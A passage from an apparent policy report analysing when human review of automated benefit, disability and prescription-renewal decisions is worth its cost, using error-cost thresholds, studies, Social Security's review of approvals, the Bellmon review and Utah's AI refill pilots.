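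They propose matching the amount of testing to the tool's risk. A low-risk tool might need only a benchmark test or a small pilot, while a high-risk tool might need a controlled trial and continuous checks. An agency with no record of its clerks' accuracy could start measuring clerks and software at the same time, and could easily sample approvals as well as denials. But a court enforcing due process would have grounds to require only the sampling of denials, so a legislature that wanted both sampled would have to require it explicitly.

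## Where does an error-cost calculation place human review?

Software that estimates how likely each claim is to be valid lets an agency compare the costs of approving, denying and reviewing that claim, without relying on averages as *Mathews* does. When wrongful denials do far more harm than wrongful approvals and the agency has set the software's threshold sensibly, most of the range of probabilities in which review is worth its cost lies among the approvals, though one might expect it to lie among the denials.

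### The best threshold without reviewers

Let p be the probability that a claim is valid, D the cost of a wrongful denial and A the cost of a wrongful approval. Correct decisions cost nothing. An approval is wrong with probability 1 − p, so approving has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. A denial is wrong with probability p, so denying has an expected cost of pD. The machine should approve when (1 − p)A is less than pD, which rearranges to:

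**p > A/(A + D)**

With equal costs, the threshold for approval is a 0.5 probability that the claim is valid. If a wrongful denial costs ten times as much as a wrongful approval, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.091, so the machine should approve claims that are up to ten times as likely to be invalid as valid. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula for software that sorts cases into two classes. Its example is the opposite case, in which a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because paying out on a fraud would cost much more than annoying a customer.

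Elkan also warned that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. A well-known German loan dataset assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. An agency can easily make the same mistake with benefits. If it counts the $1,000 its fund loses through a wrongful approval, it must also count the $1,000 the fund keeps through a wrongful denial, so D is the claimant's loss minus the fund's saving.

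### The review band

Now suppose that a person can review the claim at cost c and always gets the right answer. Review is cheaper than denying when c < pD, and cheaper than approving when c < (1 − p)A. Both conditions hold, and review pays, when:

**c/D < p < 1 − c/A**

This range is the review band. At the threshold, approving and denying have the same expected cost, AD/(A + D). At any other probability, one of them has a lower expected cost, so review saves the most at the threshold. If c is more than AD/(A + D), there is no band and people should review nothing.

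C. K. Chow published a version of this idea in 1970 for software that may decline to classify a doubtful case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the two-outcome form, in which every error costs 1, declining costs c, and the software should decline when p lies between c and 1 − c. Setting A and D to 1 in the formula above gives the same band, centred on 0.5. Similarly, in medicine, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives two threshold probabilities of disease. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test between them.

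With unequal costs the band is lopsided. The part above the threshold, where the machine would approve, has this width:

(1 − c/A) − A/(A + D) = [AD − c(A + D)] / [A(A + D)]

The part below the threshold, where it would deny, has this width:

A/(A + D) − c/D = [AD − c(A + D)] / [D(A + D)]

The two widths have the same numerator, so the first divided by the second is D/A. If a wrongful denial costs ten times as much as a wrongful approval, the band extends ten times as far into the approvals as into the denials.

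Suppose a wrongful denial costs D = $10,000, a wrongful approval costs A = $1,000 and a review costs c = $500. The machine then approves any claim with more than a 0.091 probability of being valid, and review is worth its cost when that probability is between 0.05 and 0.50. About 91% of that band's width covers claims the machine would approve. If a claim has a 30% chance of being valid, the machine is right to approve it rather than deny it, because the expected cost is $700 for approval and $3,000 for denial. A $500 review is cheaper than either, but adverse-only review would miss this claim because it covers only denials.

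This result follows because the threshold already accounts for the harm from wrongful denials. If the machine denies a claim only when its estimated probability of being valid is below 0.091, every denied claim has an estimated chance of at least 91% of being invalid. The same threshold makes the machine approve many claims that are probably invalid, and human review can reduce the expected cost of errors most on those claims.

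### What happens when the threshold moves

If the machine instead denies every claim below 0.50, the review band still runs from 0.05 to 0.50 because the costs have not changed. Every claim in the band is now a proposed denial, so reviewing only denials is optimal, provided that reviewers may skip those below 0.05. Whether choosing cases for review by the machine's decision picks out the right ones therefore depends on the machine's threshold.

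The table gives the average cost per claim for several arrangements, using the same figures and assuming that claims are spread evenly over probabilities from 0 to 1.

| Machine denies below | What people review | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | nothing | $455 |
| 0.091 | every denial | $459 |
| 0.091 | claims from 0.05 to 0.50 | $363 |
| 0.50 | every denial | $375 |
| 0.50 | nothing | $1,375 |

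At a threshold of 0.091, adverse-only review is slightly worse than no human review, because reviewing denials that were almost certainly right costs more than correcting the few wrong ones saves. At a threshold of 0.50, the same rule comes within about $12 of the best possible arrangement.

If the law required human review of every denial, an agency that counted all these costs would move its threshold. Its software could then only approve a case or refer it to a person, at a cost of $500. Approving costs less when (1 − p) × $1,000 is less than $500, which is when p is above 0.50. An adverse-only law can therefore work well if the agency resets its software to suit it. The result is approve-only automation with a demanding standard for approval.

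In that design, a threshold of 0.50 is sensible only because people examine the claims that fall below it. If reviewers accept every decision the machine recommends, the cost per claim is at least $1,375, as the table's last row shows. That is three times the cost of using the machine alone with a threshold of 0.091. A legislature that relies on adverse-only review therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reviewers.

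### Two tests of the calculation

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested the calculation on a model that uses weather and flow measurements to judge whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is above 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They set illustrative costs of 100 units for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. In this report's terms, a missed warm day is a wrongful denial and a false alarm is a wrongful approval.

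An expert should check a day the model classifies as safe if the chance of error exceeds 1% (1/100), and a day it classifies as warm if that chance exceeds 33.3% (1/3). The review range therefore covers days with a probability of being warm between 0.01 and 0.667. Because the model classifies a day as warm only when that probability is above 0.5, about three-quarters of the range's width covers days classified as safe. If the model had used the cost-based threshold of 3/103 (0.029) instead, 97% of the width would have covered days classified as warm.

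Over 1,208 test days, a cost-adjusted threshold with no reviewers cost 0.596 units a day. Chow's rule, applied to the model's stated confidence, sent 31% of days to an expert and cut the cost by 30%, to 0.416. The paper's figures imply that the unadjusted model cost about 2.6 units a day, so adjusting the threshold had saved far more. An agency that adds reviewers before fixing a badly set threshold is probably starting with the more expensive remedy.

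The experts in that comparison were simulated and never wrong. The task was also easy: a model given only the month reached 94.1% accuracy, against 92.7% for the study's model. When Yu and colleagues cut the cost of a missed warm day from 100 to 5, their referral method cost slightly more than leaving every decision to the machine.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested a different way of picking doubtful cases on 15 public datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. Missing a rare case cost 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. The average cost per case was 0.682 with the usual 0.5 threshold, 0.510 with a cost-adjusted threshold and 0.313 with review. However, a summary elsewhere in the paper gives the average cost with the cost-adjusted threshold as 0.340, which would make the gain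 from review much smaller. Both studies support the prediction that people add something beyond a well-set threshold, but neither used benefit claims or real reviewers.

### Width is not caseload

A wide band need not contain many claims, because software often gives most cases a probability near 0 or near 1. Muric and Minton (2026) observed this in their own record-matching system in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. They simulated 10,000 cases with half the scores clustered near each end. If benefit claims followed that pattern, the band in the worked example would contain about 1,225 denials and 2,829 approvals. The approvals' part of the band is ten times as wide as the denials' part but would hold only 2.3 times as many claims. If a program had a large cluster of claims just under the threshold, most of its worthwhile reviews could even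 be among the denials.

Under the same pattern, another 946 denials would fall below 0.05, where review costs more than it is expected to save. A law that required human review only of adverse decisions would cover all 2,171 denials, including these 946 (44%), but none of the 2,829 doubtful approvals.

An agency may also have too few reviewers to cover the whole band. Yu and colleagues prove that it should review the claims with the largest expected savings first, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before. In the worked example, savings peak at $409 at the threshold and fall to zero at either edge of the band. If staff have time only for claims where review saves at least $200, they should cover those between 0.07 and 0.30. This narrower band still extends ten times as far into the approvals as into the denials, so a shortage of staff is not in itself a reason to favor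 reviewing denials.

Review also delays claims, which hurts people with valid claims more than others. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, describes an earlier cost function that allows different review costs for valid and invalid claims. If waiting for review costs a valid claimant $300 on top of the $500, the upper edge of the band drops from 0.50 to about 0.38, while the lower edge barely moves. Delay is therefore a reason to send fewer of the likely valid claims to review.

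Guan adds that the costs are often hard to estimate and may change over time. When nobody can agree on D and A, an agency could limit how many people in each group it sends to review. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, built a method with a separate limit for each class. In one test, an older method with a single overall limit of 30% referred 73% of the rarer class, while the new method, with a 30% limit for each class, referred 28%. A single limit could therefore hide long delays for a small group of valid claimants. But to choose separate limits, the agency must still judge which group matters more, even if it no longer expresses that judgment in dollars.

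### Fallible reviewers

If reviewers err on a fraction e of the cases they see, whether the claim is valid or not, the expected cost of a review rises from c to c + e[pD + (1 − p)A]. Yu and colleagues use the same expression. Putting it into the worked example gives these bands:

| Reviewer error rate | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width among approvals ÷ width among denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.500 | 10.0 |
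| 5% | 0.058 | 0.310 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.066 | 0.211 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 0.085 | 0.107 | 2.9 |
| 22.5% or more | none | none | none |

The upper edge falls much faster than the lower one rises. A reviewer who checks an approval can save at most $1,000, but can also turn a valid claim into a wrongful denial that costs $10,000. A reviewer who checks a denial can't add that harm, because the claim would be denied without review. Careless review is therefore more dangerous for approvals, which counts in favor of an adverse-only rule.

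How far the upper edge falls depends on which mistakes reviewers make. If they approve every valid claim but also approve 10% of the invalid ones, it falls only to 0.44. An agency could encourage that pattern by telling reviewers to overturn an approval only on clear evidence.

A formula that assigns the same loss to every error can misplace the cut-off for review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives such a formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under it, a person should check a reading when its probability of being correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. With r = 5%, c = $500 and L = $1,000, the cut-off is 0.45. The correct upper edge in the benefits example is 0.31, because a reviewer might turn a correct approval into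 a wrongful denial, which costs much more than a wrongful approval.

Yu and colleagues show that human reviewers make the whole system more accurate only if they beat the model on the cases referred to them, however well the model does elsewhere. In the river study, the model was right on 93.05% of the days that the team's own method referred to experts. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Whether real caseworkers and clinicians are that accurate has to be measured.

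Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so review breaks even on cost at a different reviewer error rate than it does on accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that review saved money as long as reviewers erred less than 18% of the time. In the river case, reviewers who erred 30% of the time produced a cost of 1.563 a day, even after the method had allowed for their mistakes, compared with 0.596 for the cost-adjusted threshold with no reviewers.

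Fixed error rates may, however, understate what a good reviewer can do. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) points out that the medical model treats each test result as a yes or no, although many tests give a graded result. A doctor can require a higher reading when the disease is unlikely, and ignoring this leads to too little testing. Similarly, a caseworker who knows before reviewing a claim that it has a 40% chance of being valid can decide how much contrary evidence to require before refusing it. In that case, the bands in the table are somewhat too narrow.

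### When the probabilities are wrong

The band is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the claims it scores at 0.30, for example, are valid. Suppose it scores a group of claims at 0.55, but only 40% of them are valid. The machine approves them without review at an expected cost of $600 each, although a review would have cost $500.

A model can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors. It ranked risky days slightly better than the first model's own confidence did, but using it cost 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule, which relies on that confidence. The team had only 1,195 days of data for learning to estimate risks as low as 1%, and the first model had been wrong on about 8% of those days. When the team tried a deliberately overconfident first model, Chow's rule cost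 1.478 a day and the second model 0.566. Relying on the software's own confidence therefore keeps costs low only if that confidence is well calibrated.

Poor calibration can also make human review look more valuable than it is. With a calibrated model and a cost-based threshold, the break-even price of a review can never exceed AD/(A + D), where A and D are the costs of the two errors. This limit is always less than the cost of the cheaper error. Singh and colleagues report a break-even price of 4.35 when a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 50, but the formula gives a maximum of 0.98. This suggests that their reviewers were partly making up for bad probabilities, which recalibrating the model might have fixed at a lower cost.

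Even a calibrated model's scores become inaccurate when the mix of claims changes. Elkan derived a correction for the simplest case, where only the share of valid claims changes. Suppose an agency trained its model when 80% of claims were valid, and mass layoffs then raised that share to 95%. A claim that the model scores at 0.50 now has a 0.83 chance of being valid, and one scored at 0.05 has a 0.20 chance. Without the correction, the system would leave the second claim outside the review band, although it now belongs well inside.

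Larger changes can require human review of every case. Yu and colleagues applied their model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A separate check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so experts reviewed everything. Assuming the experts made no errors, this approach had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. Chow's rule relied on the model's misplaced confidence and did not have the lowest cost at any station. An agency that buys software trained in another state might likewise start by reviewing both approvals and denials, and reduce review only after checking the software's probabilities against local cases.

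According to a formula that Lonkar gives, an agency would have to audit 59 low-scored claims and find none valid to be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty such claims is valid. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would have to audit about 2,995 and find none valid.

### What can justify reviewing only denials

The calculation assumes that whoever sets the threshold counts everyone's losses. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why this assumption often fails. They treat agencies and companies as agents that decide on the public's behalf but have interests of their own. Approvals may cost the decision-maker money while the benefits go to claimants. Wrongful approvals may also be more visible to supervisors than wrongful denials. Either gives the decision-maker a reason to err toward denial. Automation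 leaves that reason in place and moves the choice from the clerk to the people who design or buy the software.

In the worked example, suppose a wrongful denial costs the patient $11,000 and saves the insurer $1,000, so D is $10,000. An insurer that counted only $2,000 of the patient's loss would put D at $1,000 and set its threshold at 0.50. By society's costs, the band would still run from 0.05 to 0.50, but every case in it would now be a denial. An adverse-only rule would therefore assign reviewers to the cases where the insurer does harm by ignoring much of the patient's loss, which is probably the best reason for such a rule in private health insurance.

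The rule can also correct the insurer's incentives. Suppose an insurer cares only about its own money and faces a $1,000 claim. If nobody appeals, denying costs it nothing, so it denies everything. If the law requires a $500 review by an honest and accurate clinician, proposing a denial costs the insurer $500 plus the chance of having to pay the claim anyway. Approving is then cheaper whenever p exceeds 0.50, the same threshold for automatic approval that an agency counting everyone's losses would use. But if the clinician signs every denial for $5, the insurer goes back to denying every claim, at $5 each.

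Cofone and Strandburg think an excess of wrongful approvals is sometimes right, as with food stamps, where refusing a family in need almost certainly costs society more than helping a family that is not. A decision-maker who expects many complaints may also approve too many claims rather than too few. Complaints protect people unequally, because groups with less money and influence are less able to seek redress. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose that decision-makers disclose their rates of both errors, overall and by group, and justify any marked imbalance. That would address a badly set threshold directly, whereas reviewing denials corrects its effects one claim at a time. An audit of both error rates would also be harder to evade than a review of denials, which an insurer could avoid by relabeling some of them.

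Evidence that only the claimant holds is a separate reason to review denials rather than approvals. A warehouse worker about to be refused has good reason to produce a dismissal letter, but one about to be paid by mistake has good reason not to mention a resignation letter. Reviewing approvals is therefore likely to catch fewer errors. If reviewers detect only 60% of invalid claims among the approvals, the upper edge of the band in the example falls from 0.50 to 0.17. If they detect only half, reviewing approvals never saves more than it costs. This argument is weaker where somebody else holds the missing evidence and wants to provide it, as the worker's former employer often does.

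*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person who reports private information to a decision-maker that is sometimes an algorithm following a fixed plan and sometimes a human using discretion. The reports remain informative only if the person expects some chance of facing the human, although that chance can be very small. The model does not cover rules that send only denials to human review, but under such a rule, a claimant who knows which answers produce an approval has no prospect of facing a human. Reviewing a small random share of approvals might restore that prospect at little cost.

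Denials can also be harder to undo. A patient sent home too early may never recover the lost weeks of rehabilitation, while an agency can stop a mistaken weekly payment once it notices. This does not by itself favor reviewing denials, because if wrongful approvals are cheap to reverse, the machine can approve more. In the example, if reversal cut the cost of a wrongful approval to $500, the band would disappear and review would not be worth its cost for either decision. Reversibility matters more for timing. Review of a denial has to come before the decision takes effect, while review of a payment can often wait until better wage records arrive. Waiting may make the review cheaper and more accurate, as long as the agency does not charge the claimant for its own mistake.

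Unlike these reasons, the right to be heard doesn't depend on the threshold. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own." The software ranks households, and a person who can be asked "why?" makes the final judgment. The model was tested on a synthetic population, so the paper offers a principle, not evidence about results. The principle requires review even for denials below 0.05, where the calculation would omit it. If claims are spread evenly, reviewing one of those denials costs an average of $250 more than it saves. The review is still worthwhile if it lets the claimant take part and being heard is worth at least $250 to them.

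## When does a wrongful approval do serious harm?

In the worked example of the error-cost calculation, a wrongful approval cost $1,000, a tenth as much as a wrongful denial. Some wrongful approvals cost far more, and a few can injure someone. How safe it is to leave approvals to software depends on who a mistake harms and how long it goes unnoticed.

### Who pays, and for how long

The loss from a wrongful approval usually falls first on the fund, which spreads it thinly over many people. Other wrongful approvals harm people outside the transaction. If software renews the license of a truck driver with disqualifying seizures, the risk falls on everyone else on the road, and none of them knows there was a decision to contest.

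A wrongful approval can also harm the recipient, even if no one later demands repayment. A frail patient who didn't need two weeks in a rehabilitation hospital may catch an infection there.

Most of these losses grow the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose the warehouse worker receives $400 a week by mistake. The agency will have paid out $800 if it notices after two weeks, but $10,400 if it notices after 26 weeks, the usual maximum in most states. If the other costs from the earlier example stay the same, a $500 review is worthwhile for claims with up to a 38% chance of being valid when a mistake would last two weeks, and up to a 95% chance when it would last 26.

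Recovering a wrongly approved payment only moves the loss from the fund to the worker, who is probably less able to bear it, though agencies tend to regard payments as reversible because they can demand the money back. The worker bears this loss even when the debt is correct, and software has sometimes calculated debts incorrectly. Medical approvals are even harder to reverse, because stopping a drug doesn't undo a hemorrhage it has already caused.

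### Pandemic unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance lost large sums to wrongful approvals during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. That was 11% to 15% of all the benefits paid in that period.

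GAO extrapolated the figure from a sample. Its earlier, cruder estimate was a little over $60 billion. The Labor Department objected that the newer model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" but did not dispute that fraud had been rampant at the start (Government Executive, *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says*, 2023).

Congress had created four emergency programs in a hurry, and GAO says unprecedented demand and the need for speed together raised the risk. Congress and the states had also relaxed several of the usual checks. One of the new programs, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered self-employed and gig workers, whose earnings do not appear in the wage records that employers file. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, these applicants only had to certify that the pandemic had put them out of work. Congress did not require them to document their past work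 until that December. Many states also suspended the requirement to look for work and dropped the unpaid first week, which had given agencies some time to hear from employers before paying.

A self-employed applicant also had no former employer to contest the claim or appeal its approval. The emergency program therefore handled these claims without wage records and without the only outsider who had a reason to look for wrongful approvals.

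Mandatory human review of approvals probably would not have saved most of the money. A caseworker would have had nothing to check a self-certified form against, and a claim made with a stolen identity would have shown a real person's correct details. Checking identities and bank accounts against other records would have helped more, and software can do much of that. Requiring a person to read every claim would also have delayed payment to millions of people who had just lost their jobs.

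The error-cost calculation treats each claim separately. This is more reasonable for honest mistakes, which are mostly unrelated from one applicant to the next, than for fraud. A thief who gets one false claim approved has learned what the system accepts and will send more like it, so a low error rate this month may not last. A reviewer who finds one false claim may also uncover dozens that use the same address or bank account. Reviewing even a small random sample of approvals can therefore prevent losses beyond the errors it directly corrects.

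States reported finding $55.8 billion in overpayments, and classed only $5.3 billion of that as fraud. They had recovered $6.8 billion, including $1.2 billion from fraud, which is roughly 1% of what GAO thinks was stolen. More than four-fifths of the recovered money came from overpayments not classed as fraud. Thieves are hard to find, but someone who filled in a form wrongly under their own name has an address and perhaps a tax refund that the state can seize. The fund therefore absorbed nearly all the losses from fraud, while ordinary recipients had to repay part of the money lost to honest mistakes.

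### Social Security's review of approvals

Congress requires something close to the reverse of adverse-only review for Social Security disability benefits. State agencies make the first decision on each application. Under 42 U.S.C. 421(c), federal reviewers must examine at least half of the states' approvals, whether initial or on reconsideration, before any money is paid. Congress later extended the rule to adults claiming Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the means-tested program, where the 50% minimum has applied since fiscal year 2008.

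The statute requires the agency to select for review, as far as feasible, the approvals most likely to be wrong. Social Security uses a statistical model to score approvals for risk of error, and people review the files it picks out. In fiscal year 2024, reviewers examined 43% of initial approvals for disability insurance alone, but 71% of those where the applicant also qualified for SSI.

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives these results for that year:

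| | Disability insurance, with or without SSI | SSI only |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals reviewed | 265,611 | 88,885 |
| Share of all approvals | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Returned to the state for correction | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Changed to a denial | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Still denied after all appeals | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Federal savings per dollar spent | $14.00 | $3.30 |

The agency also reviewed 3,675 decisions to continue existing benefits, but those reviews changed very little. Altogether it spent $74 million, including appeals, and expects to save $919 million over the recipients' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent.

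These error rates are low, and in the earlier illustration based on *Mathews*, reviewing approvals with a 2% error rate cost more than it saved because each mistake cost only $3,000. Here, however, permanently reversing an approval saves the government about $291,000 on average, since disability benefits can last for decades and bring Medicare coverage. A review costs about $207, so the government saves money even if only one review in 1,400 leads to a permanent denial.

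The review comes before payments begin because a mistaken approval is much harder to correct afterward. Once payments start, Social Security generally needs evidence that the person's condition has improved before it can stop them.

The $74 million savings figure makes the program look better than it is, however, because it includes the government's cost of handling appeals but not what applicants lose while they wait. Social Security estimates that reviewers' objections will turn about 5,700 approvals into denials, and that about 3,200 of those denials will survive appeal. So roughly 45% of the people whose approvals are reversed will eventually get their benefits, after a long wait. Some may win because their health has worsened or they have found new evidence, but some were presumably entitled from the start.

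The savings would also include benefits not paid to people who were entitled to them but gave up without appealing. The annual report doesn't show how many of the 3,200 lasting denials are of this kind. It also leaves out the delay for everyone else. The state's decision stood for more than 98% of the applicants whose approvals were reviewed, but they had to wait for a federal official to confirm it.

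An average return of $12 also doesn't justify setting the quota at 50%. If the model ranks cases well, the last approvals selected for review are the least likely to be wrong, so reviewing them saves less than average. A 30% quota might capture most of the savings, and a 70% quota might still save more than it costs. For SSI, where the average return is only $3.30, the last few thousand reviews may well cost more than they save.

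The Social Security Administration also checks whether state denials comply with its policy, according to its *Annual Data for Disability Denial Reviews*. But the 50% requirement applies only to approvals.

### The Bellmon review

Public Law 96-265 of 1980, which introduced the 50% requirement, also contained the Bellmon Amendment. The amendment required Social Security to resume reviewing, on its own initiative, decisions by its administrative law judges, who hear the cases of people whom the states have refused. The judges are agency employees, but federal law protects their independence in deciding cases. Congress was worried about how often they overturned the states and how much they differed from one another.

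The agency began its reviews in October 1981 with the judges who approved the most claims. Under the original plan, described in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), the agency would review every approval by any judge who approved 70% or more of claims. This covered 106 judges, about 13% of the total. The Appeals Council, the highest review body within the agency, could reverse a decision or send it back. To get off the list, a judge at first had to hold the share of approvals that the Council acted on to 5% for three consecutive months. A memorandum from Louis Hays, the associate commissioner in charge, warned of unspecified "other steps" if a judge did not improve.

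There was a reasonable argument for starting there, since claimants could already appeal denials but nobody appealed approvals. A study for Congress had also found that the Council would have changed a larger share of approvals from judges with above-average approval rates. The agency found serious faults in decisions from Fort Smith, Arkansas, where judges approved about 90% of claims. One judge there had been relying on court cases that did not conform to the agency's regulations, and that judge's decisions improved markedly after training.

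But Hays had also received advice to review denials. An internal working group had concluded in August 1980 that review should include some of them, to avoid bias. The agency's lawyers suggested the same, but Hays disagreed. Hays's performance plan listed lower approval rates as an objective. Hays testified that this objective meant better decisions, which could be expected to lower the rates.

The judges' association sued, arguing that the program pressured judges to deny claims. Judge Joyce Hens Green largely accepted the factual complaint. She found that the agency had an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and that judges could reasonably feel pressure to approve fewer claims. No evidence showed that any judge had knowingly given in, but Green thought it common sense that the pressure "may have influenced some outcomes" in close cases, particularly those involving subjective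 judgments about disability.

Green concluded that the program had violated the spirit of the Administrative Procedure Act, "if no specific provision thereof", but ruled against the association because the agency had already changed course. By April 1982 the agency was selecting judges by how often the Council acted on their decisions instead of by their approval rates. In mid-1983 it added some unappealed denials to its reviews. In June 1984 it stopped targeting individual judges and moved to national random samples of both approvals and unappealed denials, which Green called "undeniably a more equitable" way to check accuracy. In 1985 a claimant won a case involving the program, *Barry v. Heckler*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

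GAO later found that random selection delayed benefits for some people who had won their hearings, in many cases by about a month and in some by several months.

The Bellmon review shows how checking only one kind of decision can change how cases are decided. A judge with a doubtful case could approve it and face scrutiny, or deny it and face none unless the claimant appealed. Reviewing only denials creates the opposite pressure, toward approval. Automated decisions can shift in the same way because the people who maintain the software adjust it in response to recorded errors. If reviewers see only approvals, every error they record is a reason to make the software stricter. Reviewing only denials gives reasons to make it more lenient. Reviewing a random sample of both, as the agency eventually did, would give the people maintaining the software evidence of both kinds of error.

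### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

A wrongful approval in unemployment or disability insurance costs mostly money, but one could injure a patient in a Utah state pilot that lets software renew prescriptions. State and federal law would not normally allow automated renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

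Doctronic runs an AI health assistant that can renew some prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it may authorize another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It refers medically doubtful cases to a physician, and it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The system therefore automates only approvals, although approval is often the more dangerous outcome in this setting.

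The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) introduces that power in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal after it has gone.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

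Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases. The agreement allows written amendments, so the plan may have changed. In every phase, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a physician, so a person can still stop a bad approval.

After five months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. In the 28% of cases where the software did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other decisions overly cautious.

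If those rates hold throughout, then out of every 100 requests, the first physician would doubt about six renewals, and the second physician would also doubt two of them. Another nine patients would be referred unnecessarily. Reviewing only adverse decisions would correct those nine referrals but miss the two renewals that both physicians doubted. The 97% figure is lenient because it requires only one favorable opinion out of two. For a drug that can kill, it might be wiser to count all six renewals that the first physician doubted as possible errors.

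All these figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent evaluation. According to slides for the medical board in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, physicians agree with the software about as often as they agree with one another, and the pilot removed one drug from its list.

After about three months, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

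The lack of serious incidents is weak evidence about what the software would do alone, because a physician had approved every renewal. The number of patients is also small. If one patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm, a group of 250 would contain no such case 78% of the time. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in 400.

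Some harms would appear slowly. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment and that patients who go without one "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). Nobody would report that as an incident, because the patient would feel much the same as before. An audit of renewals would catch it only if the auditor checked whether the treatment was still the right one.

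The state refused to suspend the pilot and pointed out that a physician was still signing off on every renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026). That answers the objection only for the first phase. The better reply is in Doctronic's proposal, which says that clinicians themselves often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions may catch problems that a busy practice would miss. The board was comparing the pilot with careful reassessment, while the company was comparing it with what it says often happens. Measuring how often ordinary practices renew the wrong prescription would help settle the disagreement.

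Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, since a patient who runs out of a necessary drug may become seriously ill. How the two risks compare depends on the drug. The list of about 190 medicines includes vitamin C, for which neither a mistaken renewal nor a delay is likely to do much harm, so a physician's review is probably a waste of time. It also includes apixaban, which prevents clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Both errors can do serious harm with apixaban, so a wide range of doubtful cases deserve review. But the agreement bases its phases on the number of patients and treats every drug on the list alike, so after the first 1,250 patients a physician would be no more likely to review a renewal of apixaban than one of vitamin C.

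Review after the fact also works better for one of the two drugs than for the other. If a physician finds a mistake ten days into a 90-day supply, the patient can stop taking the drug and avoid most of the exposure. That is good enough when the treatment is merely outdated, but it may be too late for a patient who has started another medicine that makes bleeding more likely.

Utah has since approved more pilots. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered four, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's software renews psychiatric prescriptions, and here too a physician must review the first 250 requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the pilot's terms also require the software to refer patients to a clinician in certain circumstances, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy, whatever it would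 otherwise have decided. Unlike the review phases, these referrals do not depend on how many patients the system has already served, so a pregnant patient would still see a clinician even after the system had handled thousands of renewals without incident.

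## What happened when benefits agencies automated denials and debts?

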